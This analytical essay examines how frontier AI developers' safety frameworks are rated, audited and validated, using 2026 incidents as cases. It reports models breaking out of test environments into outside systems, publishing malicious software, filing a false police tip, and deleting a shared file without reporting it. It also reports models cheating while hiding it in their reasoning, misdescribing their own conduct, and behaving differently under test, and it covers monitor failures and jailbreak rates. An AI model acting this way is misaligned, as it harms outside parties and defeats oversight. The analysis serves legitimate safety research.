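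*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) divides the four parts into 65 criteria. SaferAI's researchers score each criterion at 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100 per cent. A score of 0 means the document does not mention the subject, 50 means it covers the subject moderately but with important gaps, and 100 means it meets the highest possible standard. A commitment worded "we will" scores higher than one worded "we may consider". The researchers weight the criteria by importance within each part, and the four parts count equally towards the total. For some criteria they use the higher score of two alternative approaches, so a company with weak internal testing can still earn full marks by having outsiders test its models thoroughly.

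### One criterion worked through

Criterion 2.1.1.1 requires a company to define its risk tolerance, at least in words, for every type of risk it covers. For example, it could define its tolerance in terms of economic damage for cyberattacks and deaths for biological weapons.

Meta scored 75 per cent because it lists catastrophic outcomes for each type of risk, such as widespread economic damage from large-scale fraud. xAI scored 50 per cent, with figures for misuse (more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage) but no comparable ones for loss of control. Google DeepMind scored 10 per cent because it refers to a "heightened risk of severe harm" without defining the term and explicitly does not set a risk tolerance for misaligned models (those that pursue aims their developers did not intend).

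The next, harder criterion requires the company to combine severity with probability, as in "less than a 1 per cent chance a year of more than $500 million in damage". No company does this. OpenAI, which scored 10, defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but doesn't state an acceptable probability. Meta also scored 10, for expressing hope that the field will learn to quantify risks.

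Across these and a few related criteria, Meta scored 22 per cent for setting a risk tolerance, the best result of any company. It scored 27 per cent for risk analysis as a whole and 21 per cent overall. If all 65 criteria counted equally, raising Meta's score on the first criterion from 75 to 100 would add only about 0.4 points to its total. A disagreement over one criterion therefore matters far less than it could under the CMM's gating rule.

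### Twelve frameworks

Stelling and colleagues scored all twelve companies that had published the frameworks they promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul. The median total was 18 per cent, and Cohere had the lowest at 8 per cent. The table shows the top five and xAI. Its last column is the plain average of the first three parts.

| Company | Identification | Analysis | Treatment | Governance | Total | Without governance |
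|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% | 34% | 29% |
| OpenAI | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% | 33% | 33% |
| G42 | 17% | 18% | 24% | 38% | 24% | 20% |
| Meta | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% | 21% | 23% |
| Google DeepMind | 22% | 21% | 27% | 11% | 20% | 23% |
| xAI | 22% | 21% | 5% | 16% | 16% | 16% |

Nine of the twelve companies scored at least 50 per cent for explaining how they decide whether to release a model. They did worst on the risks that are hardest to foresee. Eight scored 0 for searching for unknown types of risk, and the other four scored 10 per cent. The median score for measures against loss of control was 6 per cent.

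Stelling and colleagues also calculated what a company would score if it copied the best existing provision for each criterion. It would score 51 per cent overall, ranging from 75 per cent for governance to 28 per cent for risk analysis. They suggest that good governance practices already exist but few companies have adopted them, while good methods of risk analysis may not exist yet. That seems right, because a developer could copy a bank's risk committee this year, but no other industry has a method it could copy for estimating how likely a future model is to escape control.

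G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, came third although it is not among the leading developers. The study discloses that SaferAI had helped write G42's framework. The scores may still be fair, but this connection resembles Infosys's connection to the maturity model under which it reached level 5.

### Whether the companies changed or the method did

SaferAI's results for the five companies it has rated since 2024, excluding Mistral, look like a simple record of progress and decline:

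| Company | October 2024 | July 2025 | December 2025 study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.2 out of 5 | 35% | 34% |
| OpenAI | Weak | 33% | 33% |
| Meta | Very weak | 22% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | Weak | 20% | 20% |
| xAI | 0 out of 5 | 18% | 16% |

SaferAI changed its method between its 2024 and July 2025 ratings, although Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025) describes them as the same analysis. For the July ratings, SaferAI changed the scale, rewrote the criteria and added governance, which it had left out of the first round to avoid counting the same strengths twice. It also stopped considering research papers and reports on particular models, and assessed only the developers' frameworks.

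Anthropic's 2.2 out of 5 equals 44 per cent, so its score apparently fell by nine points. Adding governance cannot explain the fall, because governance is Anthropic's best area. The narrower evidence, the stricter criteria and changes in Anthropic's policy could each have contributed, but the published scores do not show how much each did. xAI's rise is easier to interpret. It had no framework to score in 2024, so the rise shows that it has since published something, but does not show that it manages risk better.

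Meta overtook Google DeepMind partly because the scoring method changed. In 2024, when SaferAI still counted research, Google DeepMind scored twice as high as Meta. Meta then published a framework with fairly detailed threat scenarios, and SaferAI stopped counting research. In the December study, Meta leads by one point, all of which comes from the newly added governance part. Without it, the two companies have the same score.

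SaferAI used the same method in its last two rounds, which makes them easier to compare. In August 2025, xAI revised its framework, dropping a commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards and replacing a promise to notify law enforcement "immediately" with "we may notify". Its total score fell by two points. In September, Google DeepMind replaced a threshold of doubling the pace of AI research with "substantially accelerating from historical rates" and stopped naming the councils that review risk. But its new framework also covered more kinds of risk, which may be why its total score stayed the same.

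Anthropic's and Meta's scores each fell by a point, although their frameworks apparently hadn't changed, so differences of about a point are probably noise. The study's text and tables differ by more than that in places. For example, G42's governance score is 38 per cent in one and 42 per cent in the other.

These figures are for the 2025 frameworks. In February 2026 Anthropic removed its commitment to unilaterally pause development, and SaferAI updated its ratings again that July.

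### A panel instead of a checklist

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers much more than frameworks. The Institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, collected evidence on nine companies under 37 indicators, from tests for dangerous abilities to whistleblowing policies and the military use of AI. It also sent each company a survey, which five answered. Seven outside experts then gave letter grades in six domains, though not every expert graded every domain. They decided for themselves how much each indicator mattered. The Institute averaged their grades for each domain, then averaged the domains:

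| Company | Overall | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | B- | D+ | B+ |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | D+ | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C | D | B- |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | C- | F | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | D- | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | D- | F | D |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | F | F | D- |
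| Mistral | F (0.33) | F | F | D- |

"Existential safety", the domain closest to catastrophic risk, covers companies' plans and research for controlling AI that could match or exceed human abilities. Anthropic's B+ for sharing information partly offsets its D+ in this domain, although being open about a danger does not enable a company to control it.

The panel used SaferAI's indicators for safety frameworks but did its own scoring. Like SaferAI, it put Anthropic and OpenAI first, but it ranked Google DeepMind above Meta. The panel could also credit evidence that a fixed checklist would miss. For instance, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud have no published framework but still got a D-, partly because they have dedicated safety teams.

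The Institute keeps the experts' individual grades confidential, so outsiders cannot calculate how closely the experts agreed. If four experts graded each domain, and their grades had a standard deviation of half a point and independent errors, the overall score would have a standard error of about 0.1. The gap of 0.01 between Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud would be too small to be meaningful, while the gap of 0.27 between OpenAI and Google DeepMind would be almost twice the standard error of the difference.

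SaferAI is more open in this respect because it publishes a quotation and a reason for each of its 780 scores. But its researchers discussed their scores until they largely agreed, so it has no measure of how well independent scorers would agree either.

The Index has also changed. Anthropic's score rose from 2.13 in the first edition, in December 2024, to 2.66, but the first edition had 42 indicators, according to Tom's Guide's *Meta gets an F in first AI safety scorecard*. The latest edition kept 35 indicators from the previous one and added two, on serious incidents and military use, which could lower a company's grade even if the company had not changed. xAI fell from a D to an F in the first edition for which it did not return the survey. Answering the survey is itself an indicator, so some of the fall may reflect the missing response rather than worse practice.

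### What an appraiser would add

Like the CMM, SaferAI's scheme rates groups of practices, and its governance criteria resemble the CMM's supporting practices. But it has no ordered levels and no minimum score that a company must reach on every criterion. If companies had to score at least 25 per cent on every criterion to leave the bottom level, all twelve companies would remain at that level, because none scored more than 10 per cent for seeking unknown risks.

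The most important difference from a CMM appraisal is that nobody visits the company. SaferAI gives marks for promises, so Anthropic scored 100 per cent for specifying how often it will test its models. A CMM appraiser would have asked for the dates of the last few tests and spoken to the people who ran them. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that SaferAI's approach could overrate a company that breaks its promises and underrate one that does more than it publishes.

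Outsiders can sometimes tell when a company breaks a commitment. xAI's framework committed it to sharing test results, so people noticed when it released Grok 4 without a report on its tests. They would have had no way of noticing if xAI had skipped an internal test. Reviewers for the previous edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) described a persistent gap between companies' published frameworks and their actual practices, but they could see only the part of that gap that had become public.

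The new raters have one advantage over the CMM's appraisers in that the companies they grade neither choose nor pay them. But the raters' own views also affect the grades. The Index, for example, gives credit for endorsing a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and controllable, and a developer might reject that call for reasons other than carelessness.

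### Objections from the developers

Developers have said little about these grades. When the first Index appeared, Meta, xAI, OpenAI and Google DeepMind did not respond to TIME's requests for comment. After the July 2025 ratings, Google DeepMind objected that SaferAI had not considered all of Google DeepMind's safety work. Campos accepted that the company did some good research but said it made few firm commitments.

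Scorecards of AI developers measure different things, so their results are not directly comparable. An October 2023 review by the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence compared companies' statements with practices that the British government had proposed, and gave Google DeepMind 75 per cent and Meta 48. AI Lab Watch gave them 20 and 5 per cent. Google DeepMind's later score of 20 from SaferAI is therefore no evidence that its safety work got worse. SaferAI defends its focus on frameworks by arguing that a framework is a continuing commitment, while a research paper may describe an experiment the company has since abandoned. Counting every publication would also favour companies that publish a lot.

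Another objection is that companies need flexibility because nobody knows what future models will do. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, adds that fixed thresholds could put a careful company at a disadvantage if its competitors keep weaker safeguards. Stelling and colleagues reply that flexible wording may suit a document for internal learning but gives outsiders little to hold a company to. They also point out that if companies measure their risk against one another, each one that lowers its standards makes it easier for the rest to do the same.

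They credit Anthropic with explaining at length why it gave up its unilateral pause commitment, unlike xAI and Google DeepMind, which made changes without giving clear reasons. An explanation lets outsiders judge the change, but it doesn't replace the commitment. One reviewer for the Future of Life Institute thought Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

It may also be unfair to hold a new field to the standards of nuclear power and aviation, which learned from decades of accidents. Stelling and colleagues call their criteria aspirational and accept that low scores may be natural at this stage. They reply that companies could reach 51 per cent by copying one another. However, 24 of the 65 best scores came from companies outside the leading five, and a company with less capable models gives up little by promising to restrain dangerous ones. *Open Problems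 in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) argues that most standards for managing AI risk predate frontier models, while the developers' new practices often fit poorly with established risk management and may even undermine it.

Finally, detailed promises could expose a company to legal liability. SaferAI's researchers reply that this exposure is part of the accountability that frameworks should provide. The risk was largely theoretical in the United States until 2026.

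### Three state laws

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of it. The framework must also cover models that a company uses only internally. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws. The Paypers (2026), in *New York RAISE Act*, and the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026), in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, describe their main provisions:

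| Law | In force | Main provisions |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | January 2026 | Published framework; whistleblower protections; incident reports within 15 days |
| New York RAISE Act | January 2027 | Published framework; reports of critical incidents within 72 hours; fines of up to $1 million for a first violation |
| Illinois SB 315 | January 2027 | Similar duties, plus annual independent audits from 2028 |

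The New York law applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so the maximum fine for a first violation would be less than 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue for any of them. Damage to the developer's reputation might well cost it more than the fine.

These laws mostly let companies decide what to promise, which gives them an incentive to word their promises loosely. In its older framework, Google DeepMind said that its safety case, the argument that a model is safe enough, "will be updated" in response to new tests and threats. In the newer one, it says that the safety case "may be updated if deemed necessary". A regulator could show that a company had broken the first promise but would find it very hard to show that it had broken the second. Google DeepMind made this change before SB 53 took effect and may have had other reasons, but any company's lawyers could now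 recommend the same change. Stelling and colleagues note that it remains unclear what counts as a violation.

SaferAI's ratings create the opposite incentive, because vague wording loses marks. SB 53 also requires a large developer to publish a justification within 30 days of materially changing its framework, which should make it harder for companies to weaken their promises quietly.

### What an auditor would check

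The Illinois audits could provide information from inside the companies that the raters lack. Alaga and colleagues describe auditors who read confidential documents, interview key staff, examine spending, and visit the offices to run or observe safety tests. Stelling and colleagues distinguish three things an audit might cover: whether the company followed its procedures, whether its safeguards work, and whether it assessed the risks correctly.

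A hypothetical framework could require a developer to test a model's knowledge of biological weapons every three months or after a sixfold rise in performance, a schedule that the Korean company Naver has adopted. It could also require that fewer than 1 per cent of attempts to bypass the safeguards succeed and that a named officer approve each release.

To check the procedures, the auditor would compare the test dates with the performance records and look for evidence that the officer gave approval before the release. The auditor could also use interviews to find out whether the officer had ever refused a release and whether the product team had pressured the testers.

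The auditor would test the safeguards by attacking them. If 1 per cent of attempts would succeed, 300 independent attempts would still all fail about 5 per cent of the time, so the auditor would need about 300 attempts without a success to be reasonably confident that the company had met its limit. That result would apply only to the methods of attack the auditor had tried, and a determined attacker would look for others.

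Checking the risk assessment is the hardest part. The auditor would have to judge whether the test measures what an attacker would need to know, and whether 1 per cent is low enough when people may make millions of attempts. Few people have the expertise to do this, and Alaga and colleagues admit that the same is true of grading frameworks in general.

An audit can easily be limited to checking whether a company followed its own procedures. Anthropic had committed to outside reviews about once a year, but its 2025 framework limited them to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". A company could pass such a review even if its tests missed the danger or its framework required very little.

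Auditors also need to be free to report what they find. The Future of Life Institute notes that Google DeepMind and OpenAI offer to pay some outside testers of their models, which limits the testers' independence. In SaferAI's study, all twelve companies scored 0 on whether they commit to letting outside evaluators write their reports without interference.

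## What a maturity score can say about catastrophic risk

Much of the work that keeps a dangerous model under control is routine, which is the best reason to take a maturity score seriously here. Most of this work needs no new discovery, but people have to do it every time. A frontier developer has to control who can copy a model's weights, the numbers produced by training, because anyone with the weights and enough computing power could run the model. It also has to test every model before release, and notice and respond when something goes wrong.

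Suppose a developer runs 200 tests a year in which a model could do real damage if it reached the internet. If each test has an independent 1 per cent chance of starting with an open connection that nobody notices, the chance of this happening at least once in the year is 87 per cent. If a better checking procedure cuts the chance per test to 0.1 per cent, the yearly chance falls to 18 per cent. Making a routine slightly more dependable can therefore greatly reduce the risk over a year, and most of the CMM's practices are meant to make routines more dependable.

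A missing routine is also stronger evidence of a developer's ability to manage risk than an existing one. Suppose 95 per cent of the developers that could manage a severe risk have an incident response plan, but so do 60 per cent of those that could not, because a plan is easy to write. Someone who initially thinks a developer equally likely to be in either group should be 89 per cent sure that it could not manage the risk if they find no plan, but only 61 per cent sure that it could if they find one. A low score therefore deserves more weight than a high one, and the history of inflated CMM ratings is another reason to discount high scores. But the low score needs to come from someone who has examined the company's internal practices, since a developer that publishes little may still have good routines.

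### Too few catastrophes to count

Researchers could compare CMM levels with budgets and defects because every project has a budget and nearly every program has defects, but catastrophes are too rare for the same kind of comparison.

Suppose six frontier developers have each worked for four years without causing one, which makes 24 developer-years. If every developer has the same annual risk p, and the years are independent, the chance of this clean record is (1 − p)²⁴. The highest risk that still gives the record a 5 per cent chance is:

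p = 1 − 0.05^(1/24) = 0.117

At 95 per cent confidence, the record is compatible with an annual risk as high as about 12 per cent for each developer. The true risk may be far lower, but the record is too short to show that. Even if each developer's risk were 3 per cent a year, all six would get through the four years without a catastrophe about half the time. To rule out an annual risk above 1 per cent, they would need about 300 developer-years without a catastrophe, or 50 years each.

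Finding out whether highly rated developers are safer than the rest takes much longer. The usual formula for comparing two groups is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here n is the number of developer-years needed in each group, and p₁ and p₂ are the two annual risks. The constants give an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference at the 5 per cent significance level. If the risk is 1 per cent for poorly rated developers and 0.5 per cent for highly rated ones, n is about 4,700. With three developers in each group, the study would last more than 1,500 years, and the researchers would expect about 70 catastrophes in that time. Detecting even a tenfold difference, between 10 and 1 per cent, would take nearly 100 developer-years per group.

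These figures are optimistic because they assume the risk stays the same from year to year. Developers keep training more capable models, so a safe year with 2023 models is weak evidence about 2026 models.

Researchers can validate a maturity score only on events less severe than a catastrophe, such as a model escaping a test environment or someone gaining unauthorized access to files. If poorly rated developers have four such events a year and highly rated ones have two, about 12 developer-years of data per group are enough to detect the difference. Three developers in each group could provide that data in four years.

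This would be well worth doing, but it leaves two difficulties. First, careful developers find more of their own incidents, so they can look worse, a problem the company surveys also had. Second, the lesser events may have different causes from the catastrophe. A developer could halve the number of badly isolated tests without making it any harder for a spy to steal the weights, much as a software company could remove most of its minor defects and leave the severe ones. Inferring a lower risk of catastrophe from fewer lesser events therefore requires an argument about causes.

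### When nobody has the technique

A well-run process helps people apply a known method consistently, but for some of the worst risks there is no reliable method to apply. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* sorts problems by whether they come from a lack of scientific consensus, a conflict with established risk management, or poor implementation of practices that experts already agree on. A maturity appraisal is mainly useful for finding poor implementation. For example, companies have been uneven in adopting model cards, which are short documents on a model's intended uses and limits. An appraiser can easily see whether a developer writes them. But frameworks for anticipating how people might misuse a frontier model are still immature, so an appraiser could confirm that a developer had followed one carefully without knowing whether the result was useful.

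The most serious gap may be the lack of a dependable test for goals that a model pursues but does not reveal to its testers. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) warns that testing before release has become less reliable because models more often distinguish tests from real use. Suppose a developer runs 1,000 tests and sees no bad behaviour. If the tests were a random sample of the model's real work, this would rule out a rate of bad behaviour above about 0.3 per cent. If the model behaves differently when it recognizes a test, even 10,000 tests with no bad behaviour would put no upper limit on the rate in real use.

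Asking a model about its own conduct is also unreliable. Researchers at the UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) asked models whether they had done anything prohibited or suspicious. The models did not consistently acknowledge the cheating they had attempted, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. A developer could require staff to ask every model this question, record the answers and get a manager's signature. An appraiser would then see a defined, documented process that people followed, but the answers would be no more trustworthy.

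Good management still helps in one way, because a developer that keeps an honest list of what its tests cannot detect can delay a release or limit what a model may do until someone finds a better test. But companies may find it easier to set targets for work they already know how to do. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, points out that Anthropic's public roadmap of priority safety goals had no goal for alignment, the work of making models pursue the aims their developers intend.

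### The incidents of 2026

Several incidents in 2026 give a rough idea of how much an appraisal would have caught. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had escaped an isolated test environment through a previously unknown flaw and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic responded by searching 141,006 of its own test runs.

*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Anthropic found six runs in which its model, Claude, had gained unauthorized access to the systems of three outside organizations. Claude's instructions stated that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the outside firm that supplied the tests had left a connection open. In September, Anthropic added a seventh run, from January.

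UK AISI had an incident that involved no such mistake. It deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access for a security exercise, which was its standard practice at the time. In nine of 43 runs, the model took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

In a less severe case, on 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 was making up example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carrying them out. On a page about an unsolved murder, it submitted an invented eyewitness account through the Philadelphia police's tip form. The notification went to spam, and neither the police nor Anthropic knew about the tip until Anthropic found it in its logs on 28 September, as Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model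 actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) groups the case with three other kinds of unintended action on real systems, such as getting around a restriction on paid data, and says all of them had minimal impact.

Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty, meant to discourage shortcuts, to the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. The run was small and not part of any production model. Cheng quotes the figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Words associated with cheating became 61 per cent less frequent in the reasoning, but signs of cheating in the solutions rose by 26 per cent. The share of cheating that the model did not mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent. At these rates, 100 cheats at the start, 11 of them unmentioned,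 would have become about 126 by the end, 46 of them unmentioned. In a comparable run where the penalty did not reach the reasoning, the model kept mentioning its cheating about as often as before.

| Case | What an appraiser might have caught | What an appraiser would probably have missed |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's security tests | Nobody had properly checked the routes to the internet, and nobody watched the logs as the tests ran | Claude explained away signs that its targets were real |
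| UK AISI's test | Whether anyone had weighed the danger of live internet access | Claude went beyond the exercise in about a fifth of the runs |
| False police tip | The instructions did not rule out submitting forms, and the company took 72 days to find the tip | Claude invented a witness |
| Google's training run | Staff applied a penalty to the wrong part of the model's output | The model cheated more while mentioning it less |

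The failures in the middle column are ordinary, and older maturity models cover most of them. Level 2 of the CMM included supervising subcontractors, so an appraiser who followed it would have asked who was responsible for isolating the tests. Inspecting the network settings would have been more useful than reading a sample of results, because only six of 141,006 runs ended in a break-in. A random sample of 1,000 runs would have had about a 4 per cent chance of including one.

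Anthropic believes that the break-ins would not have happened if the test environments had been isolated as intended. If so, a better process could have prevented the harm without changing the model. This supports the use of appraisals, but only up to a point, because OpenAI's models escaped from an environment that its staff had isolated, and UK AISI's test had no misconfiguration to find.

### Why the first explanation changed

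In July, Anthropic judged its incidents to be closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. Claude had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation, and the company took this as a sign that the model believed it. By the end of August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) listed motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task as alignment problems, alongside the operational one. In September, Anthropic conceded that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude had written.

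The change came from experiments in which researchers restarted the models from particular points in the records and altered the evidence they saw. In the most serious incident, Mythos 5 had published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed. When the researchers made it clearer that the surroundings were real, the model acknowledged a greater chance of harm but mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Another model had stopped on its own during the original incident, which Anthropic had found encouraging in July, but it continued the attack in most of the reruns.

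Even an organization at level 5 of the CMM, which is meant to remove the causes of its defects, could easily have accepted the July explanation, closed the connection and recorded the problem as solved. Reaching the second explanation took research methods that no maturity model describes and a company willing to correct itself in public.

Anthropic had also audited its models before release, but the audits did not reveal misalignment this severe. It had never tried a security exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs of simulation and reality. An appraiser checking whether the company tested its models before release would still have found plenty of evidence that it did.

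### Two models from one company

Scores for whole companies also hide differences between their models. In December 2026 the security startup Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its own safety tests. One test measures the share of runs in which an AI agent cheats on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives the example of an agent that was supposed to free up space in a shared file store. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

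| Developer | Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Google DeepMind | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

One Google model cheated almost eight times as often as another. The average of the three Google rates is 29.8 per cent, which is not close to any of them. A single company-wide figure, such as SaferAI's 20 per cent for Google DeepMind's framework, also doesn't show how models differ, so a business that wants to use Gemini 3.8 Flash needs information about that model.

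The gap between Flash and Neon is far too large to result from Gray Swan's choice of 25 scenarios, but smaller gaps could. If a model's rate typically varies by 15 points from one scenario to another, its average over the 25 scenarios has a standard error of 3 points. The 3.9-point difference between Neon and the two Claude models could then easily be due to chance.

The Google results probably differ partly because Flash belongs to an older generation and the company has since improved. But Gray Swan lists Hydrogen and Neon only six days apart, and Hydrogen's rate is more than twice as high. CyberScoop describes UK AISI research in which a model's tendency to cheat was unrelated to its capability, and the researchers attributed this tendency to training and alignment methods. Evidently, a company can get quite different results from those methods on different models.

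A proponent of maturity models could take this as support. The CMM's designers expected results to vary less as an organization matures, and the listed OpenAI and Anthropic models differ much less from one another than Google's do. The spread across a company's models might be a better sign of its maturity than any policy document. However, there are only two or three models per company, and the companies may not be comparable, because models that differ more in size and purpose might also differ more in how often they cheat.

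### Why cheating is only a stand-in

Low-stakes cheating, such as deleting a file, is worth measuring because it may point to larger problems where more is at stake. Cawley (2026) reports this argument in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*. Some evidence for it comes from research that Anthropic published in August, as described by the Ukrainian news site InternetUA (2026). In that research, models that had learned to cheat during training went on to more serious kinds of misaligned behaviour.

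The measured cheating rate depends heavily on how the tester words the task. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) gave 22 models a set of security exercises under three sets of instructions. With no instruction against cheating, the models cheated 33.0 per cent of the time. With a list of forbidden actions and a warning of automatic failure, the rate fell to 8.5 per cent, although four models cheated more. A few sentences in the test could therefore change a developer's measured rate about fourfold. Auditors' findings also differ widely. An earlier check of logs from the same benchmark found cheating in only 0.3 per cent of them.

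A rate also leaves out how much harm each act does and how often people use the model. A model that cheats in 0.8 per cent of runs will cheat 8,000 times in a million runs. If one of those runs could cause a disaster, the low rate offers little reassurance. A more capable model that cheats at the same rate could do more damage, because it can find more effective ways to cheat.

Finally, a model that recognizes a test may cheat less than it would in real use, or more if it treats the test as a game with nothing at risk. Anthropic had this problem when it recreated the Mythos 5 incident in a simulation. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80 per cent of attempts, and two newer models did so in about 30 per cent. But the newer models acted harmfully only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated, so Anthropic could not tell how they would behave in a real system.

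### Testing the safeguards directly

Several kinds of evidence can make up for what a maturity score leaves out, though none can replace an appraisal. The most direct is an attack on the safeguards by someone independent of the developer. Gray Swan reports that one attempt to get help with biological weapons has a 2.9 per cent chance of breaking through GPT-6.2 Astra's safeguards and a 6.2 per cent chance of breaking through Gemini 4 Neon's. An attacker who breaks through does not necessarily get correct information, let alone a working weapon.

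Such figures are most useful alongside evidence about process. If attempts were independent, someone who made 100 attempts would get past Astra's safeguard 95 per cent of the time and Neon's almost every time, so the difference between the models would hardly matter. If the developer closed the account after three attempts, the chances would fall to about 8 and 17 per cent. These numbers are simplified, because real attackers learn from their failures and can open new accounts. Still, the danger depends both on how good the safeguard is, which a test can measure, and on how quickly staff act on suspicious accounts, which an appraiser can check.

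Developers can also test their safeguards on past failures, as Anthropic did with the three incidents it reported in July. Its new monitors that block actions as they happen reliably caught this behaviour. The filters that check autonomous actions in its coding products would have blocked two of the three incidents. Monitors that read a model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the worst one, because they also accepted as true Mythos 5's written claim that it was in a simulation.

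### Learning from near misses

A near miss is an event in which some defences fail but others, or luck, prevent serious harm. Near misses are far more common than disasters, so they provide information much sooner. After the July incidents, Anthropic reported finding other misconfigured test environments that had not led to any outside compromise. An appraiser who saw only the incidents with victims would underestimate how often isolation failed.

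Near misses can also help to estimate the chance of a disaster that has never happened. Suppose harm requires three failures in a row:

- a test starts with an open connection (1 run in 1,000);
- the model uses the connection to do harm (1 time in 5);
- the monitor fails to notice (1 time in 10).

Multiplying these gives one undetected harmful run in 50,000, or two a year for a developer that makes 100,000 runs.

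The multiplication is valid only if the failures are independent, and the Mythos 5 case shows why they may not be. The reasoning that led the model to continue would also have misled the monitor. If the monitor misses nine out of ten harmful runs of this kind, the developer should expect it to miss 18 a year instead of two. A maturity model that rates isolation, training and monitoring separately and then averages the ratings cannot account for one fault defeating two defences.

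The number of near misses a developer reports also depends on how many transcripts it searched. In September, Anthropic said it had scanned about 481 million transcripts and examined 9.2 million of them more closely. A developer that had checked only 10,000 might have nothing to report. Outsiders should compare near misses per million transcripts searched. They should also know how the search worked, because Anthropic's first scan missed the set of transcripts that contained the fourth incident.

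### How long a response takes

A company's response time includes at least the time it takes to notice an incident and the time it then takes to act. Anthropic acted quickly in July. It stopped all its cybersecurity tests on the day its review began, identified the three incidents the next day, and notified its partner and the affected organizations three days after that.

Anthropic was much slower to notice. It took about three months to find the earliest of those incidents, which dated from April, and it began looking only after OpenAI's disclosure. It found the January incident after about seven months and the false police tip after 72 days. The Philadelphia police called the delay over the tip "unacceptable", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). Neither of the two affected organizations that Anthropic was able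 to reach in July had noticed anything. A single rating for "incident response" would have combined the quick action with the slow detection, although slow detection is probably more dangerous than slow action when a developer's models work for hours without supervision.

Developers can measure how well they detect incidents without waiting for a real one. A company could place 50 harmless fake incidents in its logs, without telling the staff who monitor them, and record how many they find within a day. If they found 45, the true detection rate would probably be between 79 and 96 per cent. This would be better evidence than a well-written plan, as long as the fake incidents resembled the real ones that staff are likely to miss.

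### Arguing that a model is safe

Developers can combine such evidence in a safety case, which sets out a conclusion about a particular model, the claims it depends on, and the evidence for each claim. In a 2025 report, Anthropic argued that its models from that summer did not pose a significant risk of sabotage, meaning autonomous actions that contribute substantially to a later catastrophe. The report did not cover harm driven mainly by people's own intentions.

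Suppose a safety case for Mythos 5 had relied on the claim that audits before release would reveal severe misalignment. The September findings would have refuted that claim, and anyone could have seen which conclusions depended on it. The developer would have had to support those conclusions in another way, such as with better isolation, or withdraw them. A maturity score would not have changed, because the developer had carried out the audits.

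The developer usually writes the safety case, though, and can choose convenient claims and favorable evidence. A safety case also can't cover a route to disaster that nobody has imagined. Safety cases therefore need critics who can examine the evidence themselves. Anthropic has agreed to let METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, investigate its four incidents. METR can read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and question employees, who may share confidential information. The first agreement runs for eight weeks and can be extended if both sides agree.
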